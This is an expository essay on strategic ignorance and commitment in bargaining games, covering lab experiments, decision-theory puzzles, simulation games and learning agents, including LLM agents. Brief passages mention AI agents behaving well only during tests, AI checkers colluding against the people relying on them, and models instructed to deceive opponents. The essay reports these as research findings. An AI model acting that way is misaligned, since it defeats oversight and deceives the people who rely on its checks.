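The responder always knew which case applied. When interests conflicted, 11 of 16 responders were willing to accept €1 if the experimenters had told the proposer which case applied, compared with 15 of 16 if the proposer was uninformed. At these rates, an offer of the first option was worth about €4.13 to an informed proposer and €5.63 to an uninformed one. Responders who cared only about money would have accepted €1 regardless of what the proposer knew.

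Proposers gained less by choosing to stay ignorant. In one version, they could find out the responder's payoffs for free, and the responder learned whether they had done so. When interests conflicted, 40% of responders accepted €1 from a proposer who had looked, and 58% from one who hadn't. The second group had only 12 proposers, so this difference could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in the two groups' earnings.

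Ignorance did better when the responder couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. In another version, proposers who tried to find out failed half the time, and responders learned only whether the proposer had ended up informed. They accepted €1 from 68% of uninformed proposers and 40% of informed ones. Uninformed proposers earned €5.20 on average, and informed ones €4.83. The published article, *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2013), likewise concludes that ignorance pays if opponents are uncertain about intentions.

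Part of that difference in earnings comes from generosity. When proposers found out that interests conflicted, 17 out of 20 chose the second option, which paid them €4 and was always accepted by responders. An uninformed proposer who picked the first option in the same situation had a 68% chance of getting €6, or about €4.06 on average. So choosing ignorance earned the proposer hardly any more than knowingly making the fairer offer, and it mainly helped people who would have wanted the €6 anyway.

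In the version where responders knew whether ignorance was deliberate, about three-quarters of proposers still chose to find out. Only 36% of those who found out thought a responder would accept €1 from a proposer who had chosen not to know, compared with 82% of those who stayed ignorant. One of the ignorant proposers explained that not looking provided an excuse for choosing the first option.

This experiment supports Schelling's view that ignorance can be an advantage in bargaining, but not his account of how it protects someone from a threat. The proposers did not know the responder's payoffs, and the responder had made no commitment that the proposers could have avoided learning about. Their ignorance helped them because people are less inclined to punish harm that looks unintended.

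Ignorance of other facts can be a handicap. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which negotiators made lower offers to opponents who didn't know how much money there was to divide. Those opponents couldn't tell that a small offer was unfair.

### How far the results reach

Looking hurts the second mover in the demand game much less in practice than in theory. It should reduce their share from 50 points to at most 1, but in Copenhagen it reduced their average earnings only from 46 to 31. First movers held back from extreme demands, which second movers often rejected. When the rules forced second movers to look, about 22% rejected a demand for 65 points by asking for more than was left, and 70% did so when the demand was 80.

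These refusals removed most of the profit from demanding a large share. Assuming everyone else accepted what was left, first movers earned about 51 points on average by demanding 65, 49 by demanding 75, and only 24 by demanding 80. They could get almost as much as the best of these by asking for half. A narrow consequentialist would have accepted all of these demands, so the four-step argument applies less to people who refuse unfair offers than to the agents it describes.

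How often people refuse to give way depends on the game. In Huck and Müller's group with perfect reports, leaders committed to the high output 77 times, and followers gave way 69 of those times, even though this left them with a third of the total earnings. Huck and Müller had chosen the payoffs so that no outcome split the earnings equally. Followers may have felt less cheated because they had no even split to insist on.

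Practice doesn't always bring people closer to the theory. Second movers in Copenhagen learned to refuse information, but first movers in Fischer and colleagues' experiment learned to demand less. When the chance of being seen was 90%, their demands fell by about a tenth of a point per round, or 6 points over the session. The share of first movers who typically demanded the same amount whatever the chance of being seen rose from 20% in the first 20 rounds to 43% in the last 20. In both experiments, the players were learning how their opponents behaved. People who face a threat only once can't learn this way, and most second movers in Copenhagen chose to look in the first round.

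Most of the sums were small, so refusing an insulting offer cost little. The 100 points in Copenhagen were worth 20 kroner, or about $3.60, so a second mover who rejected 20 points gave up about 72 cents. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, the whole amount to be divided was worth half a euro. Jamison and Karlan note that larger stakes have changed behaviour in other economic games. If people refused less often when more money was involved, openly looking would harm them more than it did in the laboratory.

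The experimenters also made their subjects' ignorance credible, which is the hardest part of strategic ignorance. A second mover in Copenhagen who chose not to see the first mover's demand couldn't change their mind, and the first mover knew it. The results show that people can learn to use ignorance when it is guaranteed to last, but most people outside a laboratory would have to convince their opponent that they won't look.

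## How can reasoning alone expose an agent?

Even with a blindfold on, Column may still be able to work out what Row will do. If Column knows Row well enough to predict that Row will throw out the steering wheel, Column will swerve just as if it had seen Row do it. And if Row knows that Column can predict its choice, Row has the same reason as before to throw out the wheel.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game in which an agent predicts the other player's move rather than observing it. A human and an artificial agent play the demand game for $10, each writing down a whole number from 0 to 10. The agent can fully simulate the human, so it knows in advance what the human will write.

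The human has only a rough idea of how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does foresee the 9 and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. They take the game from Vladimir Slepnev, citing a 2011 forum post about a related puzzle called Agent Simulates Predictor.

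Neither player saw the other's number, and neither made a binding commitment. The better predictor loses because of what each player treats as fixed. The agent has worked out the human's number, so it takes that number as given and looks for the best reply. The human can't simulate the agent but knows one general fact about it, which is that it will foresee the human's number and best-respond. That fact lets the human choose the agent's number as well as their own. Writing 5 produces 5 and 5, and writing 9 produces 9 and 1. (The human stops at 9 because an agent that foresees a 10 gets nothing whatever it writes, and so has no reason to write 0.)

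The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* started a debate about what kind of game this is. One reader pointed out that the same thing would happen if the human showed the agent the number and left the room. Another compared it to playing Chicken with God, who would foresee that you weren't going to swerve and would have to swerve instead. A third objected that the human is also a perfect predictor, having correctly foreseen the agent's answer of 1. The human did predict that answer, but only by using a rule of thumb about the agent, and could not predict an opponent whose replies didn't follow the rule.

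The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. In a smaller version of the game in the post, the players share $3 and the human chooses between a safe demand of 1 and a greedy demand of 2. The greedy demand is better if the predictor is right more than half the time. In the $10 game, writing 9 beats a safe 5 if the chance that the agent answers with 1 is above 5/9. But an agent that knows it makes mistakes may not act on its forecast. If it thinks the human has written either 9 or 5, it does better to write 5 unless it is more than 80% sure of the 9. So the greedy demand beats the safe one only against an agent that predicts well and trusts its predictions.

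### Stupid winners

The worry that a simpler agent could beat a cleverer one came up in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had proposed *timeless decision theory*. An agent following this theory chooses as if it were deciding the output of every program that reasons the same way. Wei Dai, who devised an early version of updateless decision theory, replied with a tournament that seemed to put such agents at a disadvantage.

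The tournament uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Two of the three programs in the tournament follow timeless decision theory, and you write the third. The first two read your program's code. Then two of the three, drawn at random, play each other once without knowing which program they are facing.

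Suppose you submit an ordinary program that always defects, because defecting gets more whatever the opponent does. Each timeless program is equally likely to face its twin or your program. Its twin makes the same choice it does, so it averages 2.5 if it cooperates and gets 1 if it defects. It therefore cooperates, and your program gets 6 if it is drawn. If you submit a third timeless program instead, all three cooperate and yours gets only 5. Even someone who thinks timeless decision theory is the better theory should therefore submit the ordinary program.

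Wei Dai called this "stupid winners" and suggested that it comes from the logical order of the decisions, regardless of when each agent decides. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B has in effect moved first, because B can treat A's choice as a response to its own, while A has to take B's choice as given. An agent known by its opponents to have little computing power would then have the same advantage as a driver without a steering wheel in a game of chicken.

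Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a lot of computing power can use less of it, so it shouldn't regret having it. Wei Dai answered that the opponent may not believe the agent is holding back, since the opponent can't simulate it to check. Column had the same trouble promising not to peek. Yudkowsky also compared a program that always defects to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. The cardboard goes first, but it can't adapt to any other situation. Whoever put it into the tournament had first predicted how the other programs would respond, so the winner had done some clever reasoning.

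That last point limits what the tournament proves, but it doesn't remove the problem. Although the person who exploited them was clever, the timeless programs still earn less because they can read the code and draw conclusions from it.

Both Wei Dai and Yudkowsky had been assuming that it is bad to move second in this sense. Another participant replied that it only looked bad because people kept choosing examples in which it was. A general who knows what the enemy will do, and whose own plans are secret, has the advantage. A buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the fair price may each want the other to name a figure first. Wei Dai agreed and added rock-paper-scissors as another example. The reply fits the results for players who see their rival's choice, which hurt the follower in the quantity game, helped it in the price game, and let it win every round of matching pennies. Predicting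 the choice has the same effects when the rival knows about the prediction.

Forum writers call this ordering logical time, a term that Demski's *Logical Time* introduced to a wider audience. In logical time, a calculation comes after any other calculation whose result it depends on, regardless of clock time. An agent that works out another agent's choice and acts on the answer therefore acts after that choice in logical time.

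Demski gives the example of a chess player who imagines moving a bishop, sees that the imagined game ends in defeat, and makes a different move. The real game is later in logical time than the imagined one. Two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be later. Demski notes that this isn't always wise, because in Chicken a player in some sense wants to be earlier. Demski offers the idea as an informal aid to intuition and warns against taking it too seriously. Nobody has a formula for deciding which of two agents comes first when each knows something about the other.

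### When the agent simulates the predictor

In the 9-and-1 game, the human gains what the agent loses. But an agent's predictive power can also cost it money when nobody is trying to exploit it. Gary Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Philosophers disagree about what to do, but agents that take only the closed box usually get $1,000,000.

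Drescher's version gives the agent much more computing power than the predictor.

1. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail. It relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions.
2. The agent can simulate the predictor in detail, so it works out what the predictor has done before it chooses.
3. The agent now takes the contents of the closed box as settled. Whatever they are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so it takes both.
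4. The predictor understands the agent well enough to expect this, so it leaves the closed box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might reason that the prediction will probably match its choice, take only the closed box, and get $1,000,000. The predictor can be far from perfect. If it is right with probability p, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p on average and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000, so being the sort of agent that takes one box is better whenever p is above 50.05%.

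This predictor has no stake in the outcome and threatens nobody. The agent loses because the predictor's action depends on a forecast of the agent, and the agent's reasoning leads it to ignore that dependence. The agent could avoid the loss by disregarding the simulation's result, as Savage's freedom to ignore an observation allows, but the same difficulty arises. Once the agent knows what is in the box, disregarding that knowledge looks like giving up $1,000.

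The puzzle is harder to state exactly than it looks. Slepnev built a formal model in which the agent and the predictor both reason by searching for mathematical proofs. A comment on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a post with a similar model, notes that in both models the agent can't prove that the predictor's system of logic is free of contradictions. Perhaps such an agent is right to take both boxes, since it can't rule out that the predictor has "proved" something false. The commenter was still troubled that the agent in the model can prove that taking one box would yield nothing, but can't prove that it would yield a million.

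### Crashing into a former genius

If stupidity helps a driver win at Chicken, even a clever driver has a reason to give up its ability to respond. Suppose Row foresees that Column will swerve for anyone certain to drive straight, so Row rewrites its own program to drive straight whatever happens. Column predicts this and swerves, and Row gets a payoff of 4.

A commenter on Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) objected that Column should treat two kinds of mad driver differently. (UDT is updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior.) A driver who has always been mad will go straight whatever Column's policy is, so Column should swerve. But a "formerly smart madman" went mad only because it expected Column to swerve. If Column is the sort of agent that crashes into such drivers, a smart Row will foresee this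 and stay sane, so Column never has to crash.

Wei Dai answered that Column would need a way of not updating on its own proofs. Suppose Column has proved that Row will go straight. If Column treats this as a fact, its best response is to swerve, no matter how Row came to be mad. To go straight too and crash, Column would have to choose as though what it had proved could still turn out false, because Row's choice depended on what Column would do. Updateless decision theory tells an agent to treat its observations this way, but it doesn't cover what the agent proves. Wei Dai said that nobody knew a general way to extend it to proofs.

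The reader then tried to show that no such extension was necessary by writing a program that looks for proofs of the payoff each action guarantees and takes the action with the highest guarantee. In Chicken, this program swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. Wei Dai asked whether the reader, as a human driver, would swerve against a version of the program with vastly more computing power. Wei Dai would go straight, because the program would simulate a human who goes straight and conclude that it should swerve. The reader conceded that the human would win if willing to assume that the program's logic contained no contradictions, which meant the program lost in the same way as the agent that wrote down 1.

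Even if Column could decide to crash, it would also have to tell the two sorts of madman apart. Suppose it can't, and that smart drivers who stay sane play the equilibrium in which both sides randomise. That equilibrium is worth 2 to Column. If Column always crashes into madmen, it gains 1 for each smart driver it deters from going mad and loses 1 for each driver who was mad all along. The policy is worthwhile only if more than half of the madmen Column would otherwise meet started out smart. If a crash were worth minus 10 instead of 0, the randomising equilibrium would be worth about 2.83 to Column, and that share would have to exceed six in seven.

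Wei Dai raised a separate drawback of thinking more, which applies even to an agent that nobody can exploit. An agent that thinks a great deal can become so hard to predict that others may be unable to cooperate with it.

### Running the other player's code

Computer programs can sometimes simulate one another, which people can seldom do. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists the ability to base one's play on another agent's source code as one way AI agents may differ strategically from humans. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other. It starts with an ordinary two-player game and lets one player, the simulator, give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other player will do and then best-respond. The other player knows about this option but not whether the simulator has used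 it.

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told the AI to defect, the company takes all of Alice's savings. Alice can also pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a test environment first, and then hire it only if it cooperates. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

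| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the option to simulate (the third row), Alice walks out and both sides get nothing. That option adds an equilibrium in which she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, while the company instructs the AI to defect 7% of the time. At those rates, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Walking out is still an equilibrium, so being able to simulate makes the better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

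Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation is cheaper. If it costs $1,000 instead of $7,000, she still simulates five times in six, because at that rate the company gains nothing by defecting more often. The company now defects only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this works whenever a lack of trust is the only obstacle. Suppose both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could visibly commit to an action. Then, setting aside games with certain ties in the payoffs, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium with simulation that both players prefer to every equilibrium without it, because simulation makes the simulated player's promise believable.

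It can also make a threat believable. In another of their games, the simulator chooses up or down and the other player chooses left or right. The simulator's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If nobody can simulate, the other player chooses left, which is better for it whatever the simulator does. The simulator responds with down and gets 2. But if the other player expects to be simulated, it can choose right. The simulator's best response is then up, so the simulator gets 1 and the other player gets 2. The first outcome is still an equilibrium when simulation is free, but it is fragile, since the simulator loses nothing by simulating. If someone paid the simulator even a little to simulate, only the second outcome would remain. So being able to simulate can leave a player worse off, even when simulation is free and optional.

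In Chicken, a small subsidy for simulating has the same effect as the camera that Row knew about, and leaves the simulator with a payoff of 1. Kovařík and colleagues point out that simulation can benefit even the simulator in versions of Chicken where randomising is worse than giving way, because it prevents crashes.

### A game in which both sides lose

Kovařík and colleagues also give an example in which the ability to simulate hurts both players. Player 1 proposes a joint business to Player 2. If Player 2 accepts, the business succeeds, and Player 2 puts its profit in an account protected by a four-letter password. Player 1 can then leave the account alone or try to guess the password.

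| After Player 2 accepts | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 leaves the account alone | 100 | 100 |
| Player 1 guesses correctly | 200 | −10 |
| Player 1 guesses wrongly and goes to jail | −999 | 123 |

Suppose both players get 0 if Player 2 declines. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a blind guess would almost certainly put Player 1 in jail, so Player 1 leaves the account alone. Player 2 can rely on this, and each gets 100.

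Now suppose Player 1 can simulate Player 2 at a cost of 5. Once the money is in the account, Player 1 can simulate Player 2's choice of password and steal the profit, which leaves Player 1 with 195 instead of 100. Player 2 foresees this and expects to lose 10 by accepting, so it declines. Both players get 0 instead of 100. The same happens at any simulation cost below 100.

Player 1 never simulates anyone in this equilibrium, because the business never starts. It loses 100 only because Player 2 knows it could simulate. Player 1 would like to promise not to, but that promise is as hard to believe as Column's promise not to peek. Player 1 would gain 100 by giving up the ability in a way Player 2 could verify.

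The example assumes that simulation reveals even the results of random choices. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, the simulator learns only the probability of each action the other player might take. Player 2 can then protect its account with a randomly generated password, and the business can go ahead.

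But the same randomness can also protect someone who cheats. In one version of the trust game, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. She and Bob gain $20,000 each if it cooperates, and Bob takes her $100,000 if it doesn't. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. Once she has paid, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than five times in six, because her average gain from lending is above zero. Bob therefore has no reason to offer a robot that cooperates more often than that. Simulation then earns Alice almost nothing, so she won't pay for it, and the only equilibrium is for her not to lend.

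Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially, in which case she and Bob each gain $10,000 if it cooperates and she loses $25,000 if it doesn't. She then fully trusts only a robot that cooperates at least 88% of the time, and Bob wants her full trust enough to meet that standard. In equilibrium, Bob submits a robot that always steals in 8% of cases and the 88% robot in the rest. Alice simulates about three times in ten and otherwise trusts partially without checking. She gains about $3,400 on average and Bob gains about $17,200.

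When two agents can simulate each other, each may also be unsure whether it is real. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine two agents that watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and this repeats at each level, with a small chance each time, say 1%, that the device runs no further simulation. Only the real agents' choices count. Each agent is very probably in a simulation that others are watching, so it has a reason to behave well for their benefit.

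The paper proves that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly. Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore sustain cooperation if each defects whenever any simulation below them shows a defection. But the folk theorem applies too, so lopsided outcomes can also be equilibria. For example, one agent could demand that it defects and the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10, and threaten to defect every time if the other refuses.

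All these models depend on a faithful simulation. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that the other side might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. An agent that can tell a simulation from reality could also behave well only during tests.

### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk, named after a mythical reptile that kills anyone who looks at it, is the best-known claim that merely thinking about a threatener creates the threat. In 2010, the LessWrong user Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped build it. The prospect of punishment would give people a reason to help now. On this argument, someone who has never thought about such an AI is safe, like Schelling's shopkeeper who is never at home. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which helped make it famous.

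The argument fails at several points. By the time the AI exists, people will already have helped or not helped. Punishing them would use resources and couldn't change what they did, so a narrow consequentialist wouldn't do it. The AI would have to be an agent that carries out punishments because people's predictions of them affected the past.

Even an AI of that kind would gain from punishing people only if their behaviour had depended on whether it was going to punish them. The agent in the 9-and-1 game is exposed because it can simulate the human, so its number changes when the human's number does. People can't simulate a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. They would imagine it doing the same things whether or not it was ever going to punish anyone, so it gains nothing by following through.

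There is also no particular reason to obey this imaginary AI instead of another. One could just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for giving in to such threats, or for helping to build its rival. And the AI has no reason to threaten someone who wouldn't change their behaviour in response. Reasoning can expose an agent only if it is accurate enough to tie the agent's choice to what the other side will actually do, and a frightened reader's guess about a distant superintelligence is far less accurate than that.

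## Are artificial agents that adapt to others exploited for it?

A program can end up in Column's position without simulating anyone or reading any code, just by repeating moves that have brought high payoffs and dropping those that haven't. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested learning programs of this kind against a strategy they called Bully. For each of its own moves, Bully works out which reply would give the other player the highest payoff. It then picks the move whose reply gives Bully itself the highest payoff, and plays it every round. In Chicken, this means always going straight.

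A simple learner might keep an estimate of what each move is worth, make the move with the higher estimate, and then shift that estimate 60% of the way towards the payoff it receives. If it is used to drivers who swerve, it might start a game against Bully with estimates of 3 for swerving and 4 for going straight.

| Round | Estimate for swerving | Estimate for going straight | Learner's move | Learner gets | Bully gets |
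|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Straight | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.6 | Swerve | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | Swerve | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 1.6 | Straight | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.64 | Swerve | 1 | 4 |

From round 5 on, the estimate for swerving falls towards 1 but stays above 0.64, so the learner always swerves. Bully made its commitment known by crashing twice, without the learner seeing a missing steering wheel or knowing anything about Bully's payoffs. If a crash were worth minus 10 to each driver, the first one would make this learner swerve in every later round. Bully would then need 11 more rounds to catch up with what it would have earned in the equilibrium where both drivers randomise.

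Littman and Stone's learners used Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards how much each move is worth. The learners tried a random move one round in ten. In this version of Chicken, both drivers get 3 if they both swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. At the end of 30,000 rounds, Bully was averaging 3.375 against the simplest learner. Bully would get exactly that average if the learner went straight only when a random move made it do so, and the learner would then average 1.475. Two of these learners playing each other averaged about 2.45.

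A second strategy, Godfather, makes a conditional threat. In Chicken, it swerves as long as the other driver does, but if the other driver goes straight, it goes straight in the next round. It averaged 2.95 against a learner that could remember its own last move. In a different game, where both players do best by coordinating on the same move, Godfather earned 2.81 with that learner but only 1.39 with one that had no memory. The learner without memory couldn't connect the punishment with what it had done, so the threat couldn't reach it, just as a threat can't reach Schelling's shopkeeper who is never at home.

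Bully earned as much from the learner without memory as from the learner with it. It works as long as its victim learns which move earns more, whereas Godfather works only if the victim also learns why. Littman and Stone remark that Chicken gives players an "incentive to act stupid", and that two Bullies would crash in every round.

An agent can also benefit from following a leader. In *Learning to Commit in Repeated Games*, Airiau and Sen (2006) let learning programs announce a binding move before each round and learn whether doing so was worthwhile. In two of their games, committing raises the first player's payoff from 2 to 3. The follower's payoff rises from 3 to 4 in one game and falls from 4 to 2 in the other. The firms that chose prices and those that chose quantities differed in the same way.

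### What a no-regret learner gives away

A better learner might be expected to resist exploitation. Learners are usually judged by their regret, the difference between what they earned and what they would have earned by playing their best single move in every round against the same opposing moves. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does.

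Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much an opponent, which they call the optimiser, can extract from a no-regret learner. The benchmark is the leader's payoff, which the optimiser would get by openly committing first to the best move or random mixture of moves. In a game from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), for example, the leader gets 2 in equilibrium but 3.5 by committing to a mixture, a coin toss between its two moves, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

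Deng and colleagues proved that the optimiser can get an average payoff as close as it likes to the leader's, if the game is long enough and the learner has no move that is redundant in a certain technical sense. In Chicken, for example, the optimiser can do this by always going straight. The learner's best single move in hindsight is then to swerve, which earns 1 per round. Each time the learner goes straight instead, it adds 1 to its regret, so a no-regret learner can go straight in only a tiny share of the rounds. The optimiser therefore averages nearly 4 and the learner nearly 1.

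The guarantee of low regret that defines a good learner therefore also makes it give way. Regret is measured with the opponent's moves held fixed, even though a more stubborn learner might have faced different ones. Good's theorem relies on the same assumption.

In a repeated game, the follower also doesn't need to observe the leader's commitment, because it can learn from the effects of the leader's policy. The leader doesn't need to bind itself either, as long as it keeps making the same move.

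In some games, the optimiser can get even more than the leader's payoff. Deng and colleagues showed this for learners that favour whichever move has the best total record so far, as several popular algorithms do. In their example below, the optimiser's payoff comes first, and 0.01 replaces a small quantity that they leave unspecified.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
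| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's payoff here is 0. The optimiser would like the learner to play right while it plays bottom, but if it commits to bottom more than half the time, the learner does better with middle. Over 1,000 rounds, the optimiser can do better by changing its behaviour halfway through:

1. It plays top for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on left. Left would by then have earned the learner a total of 5 and right 0, while middle would have lost 500.
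2. It switches to bottom. After about five rounds, left's total falls below zero and the learner moves to right.
3. Middle would now pay the learner 1 per round, but it needs all 500 remaining rounds to make up its earlier losses. The learner stays with right almost to the end, and the optimiser collects 2 each time.

The optimiser averages nearly 1 per round, and the learner averages about 0. The learner has almost no regret, because repeating any single move for the whole game would not have earned it more, but it has missed a gain of nearly 500.

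A stricter standard, called no swap regret, detects this because it also compares the learner's results with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one move with another, such as middle for right. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimiser can't get more than the leader's payoff if the learner meets this standard, if the game is zero-sum, or if the learner has only two moves. The two-move result covers Chicken but doesn't help Column much, because the leader's payoff in Chicken is already 4, the highest in the table.

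### What later work has changed

Research since 2019 has shown that the stricter standard, no swap regret, is necessary as well as sufficient. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), any no-regret algorithm that holds every optimiser to the leader's payoff must meet this standard. But the protection can take a very long time to work, and games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). Some common learners can still be manipulated. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies one that rates seldom-tried options optimistically, and points out that a leader can distort the learner's records before changing strategy.

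Exploiting a learner is harder when the optimiser doesn't know the learner's payoffs. Bully, for example, needs to know the other player's payoffs to choose its move. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that even an optimiser that has narrowed these payoffs down to two possibilities has no strategy that secures the leader's payoff against every no-regret learner. A learner can therefore gain some protection by keeping its payoffs secret, even if it can't avoid responding to its opponent's moves.

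The optimiser can try to find the right commitment by experiment, but this may take very long. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of moves if the learner plays the move with the best total record so far. In the same game, the number grows much more slowly if the learner has no swap regret, even though such a learner is harder to cheat.

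Learners can also benefit from the presence of other learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two learners in which the optimiser gets strictly less than the leader's payoff, which the paper defines as what the optimiser would get if it announced its strategy and the learners responded with an equilibrium between themselves.

### Adapters and stubborn drivers in one population

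The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull (1995) studied an evolutionary contest between agents that recognise their opponents and best-respond to them, and agents fixed on one strategy. The game of Chicken shows why the best-responders may not take over, even though the fixed agents often crash.

Suppose drivers meet at random, and types that get higher payoffs become more common. Stubborn drivers always go straight. Adapters recognise them and swerve, and when two adapters meet they play the randomising equilibrium, which gives each a payoff of 2. The payoffs are then the same as when two drivers decide simultaneously whether to commit, except that the stubborn share of the population replaces the probability that the other driver commits.

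A single stubborn driver among adapters earns 4 while they earn 2, so stubbornness spreads. As before, the advantage disappears once two-thirds of the drivers are stubborn, at which point everyone averages 1.33. A driver who always swerved would earn only 1 in this population, so that type couldn't get established.

The adapters lose every encounter with a stubborn driver, but they survive because stubborn drivers crash into each other. All the drivers get lower payoffs than they would in a population of adapters. If the payoff for a crash were −10, only about one driver in ten would be stubborn, and the average payoff would be 2.66, compared with 2.83 among adapters alone.

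### Language models that learn from each other

In opponent shaping, one agent deliberately influences how another learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested it on copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b. In their version of Chicken, the drivers get 2 each if both swerve and minus 5 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. When both copies adjusted after every game of 20 rounds, each training run settled on one driver giving way to the other. Over ten runs, the two players averaged 2 each.

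The researchers then turned one copy into a shaper. It adjusted only after a block of five games, during which it could see how its opponent's play changed from game to game. The shaper earned 2.98 per round and its opponent 1.01. Early in training, it sharply reduced how often it swerved, much as Bully does. The result held against opponents that began by swerving about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

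A control experiment tested whether the shaper won just because it had more information. Two ordinary learners played Chicken, and one of them also received a running tally of the outcomes so far in the current game. With the original labels for the moves, the better-informed player earned 2.60 and the other earned 1.38. When the researchers changed the labels on the other player's moves, which changed its initial habits, the better-informed player earned 1 and the other earned 3. The extra information didn't stop a learner from giving way to an opponent that started out bolder.

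In two other games, the learner did worse than any no-regret learner would in the long run. In matching pennies it lost 0.99 per round, although the shaper showed each side about half the time and the learner could have roughly broken even by always choosing heads. In the prisoner's dilemma it earned 0.10 per round, when always defecting would have guaranteed it 1. So a language model trained by ordinary methods may lack even the limited protection of no-regret learning. But shaping helped both sides in a game about hunting together, raising each side's payoff from 1.30 to 3.96.

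### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can also learn about an opponent fairly well by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time.

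They then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one, and each run lasted ten rewrites. Some copies were told to avoid deception, some to use it where it helped, and some only to earn as much as possible. The copies that avoided deception earned only moderately less against the other two types. About 90% of the later programs reacted in some way to the opponent's earlier programs.

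In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) varied how much programs playing the prisoner's dilemma could learn about each other. The programs act on formal proofs about their opponents and aren't language models. The more they could learn, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain, and the more cooperation emerged when successful programs multiplied. Duclaux and colleagues warn that greater openness could also lead AI systems that are supposed to check each other to cooperate against the people relying on them.

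However, the prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of whether openness exposes an agent to exploitation. Defecting is the best response to either move, so no agent can induce a favourable reply by committing to one of them. Bully averaged only about 1.2 in Littman and Stone's version, where mutual defection gives each player 1. Openness lets a program commit to cooperating only with programs that cooperate back, which can benefit both sides. A similar experiment with Chicken would be more informative, since a program could gain by letting its opponent read that it will never swerve.

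### Do stronger models concede more?

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play Chicken without seeing each other's code. The models had freely available weights and ranged from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each pair played a single round 300 times. Within the Granite family, size didn't predict how often a model went straight. The version with 8 billion parameters went straight 96% of the time, while those with 3 billion and 30 billion never did.

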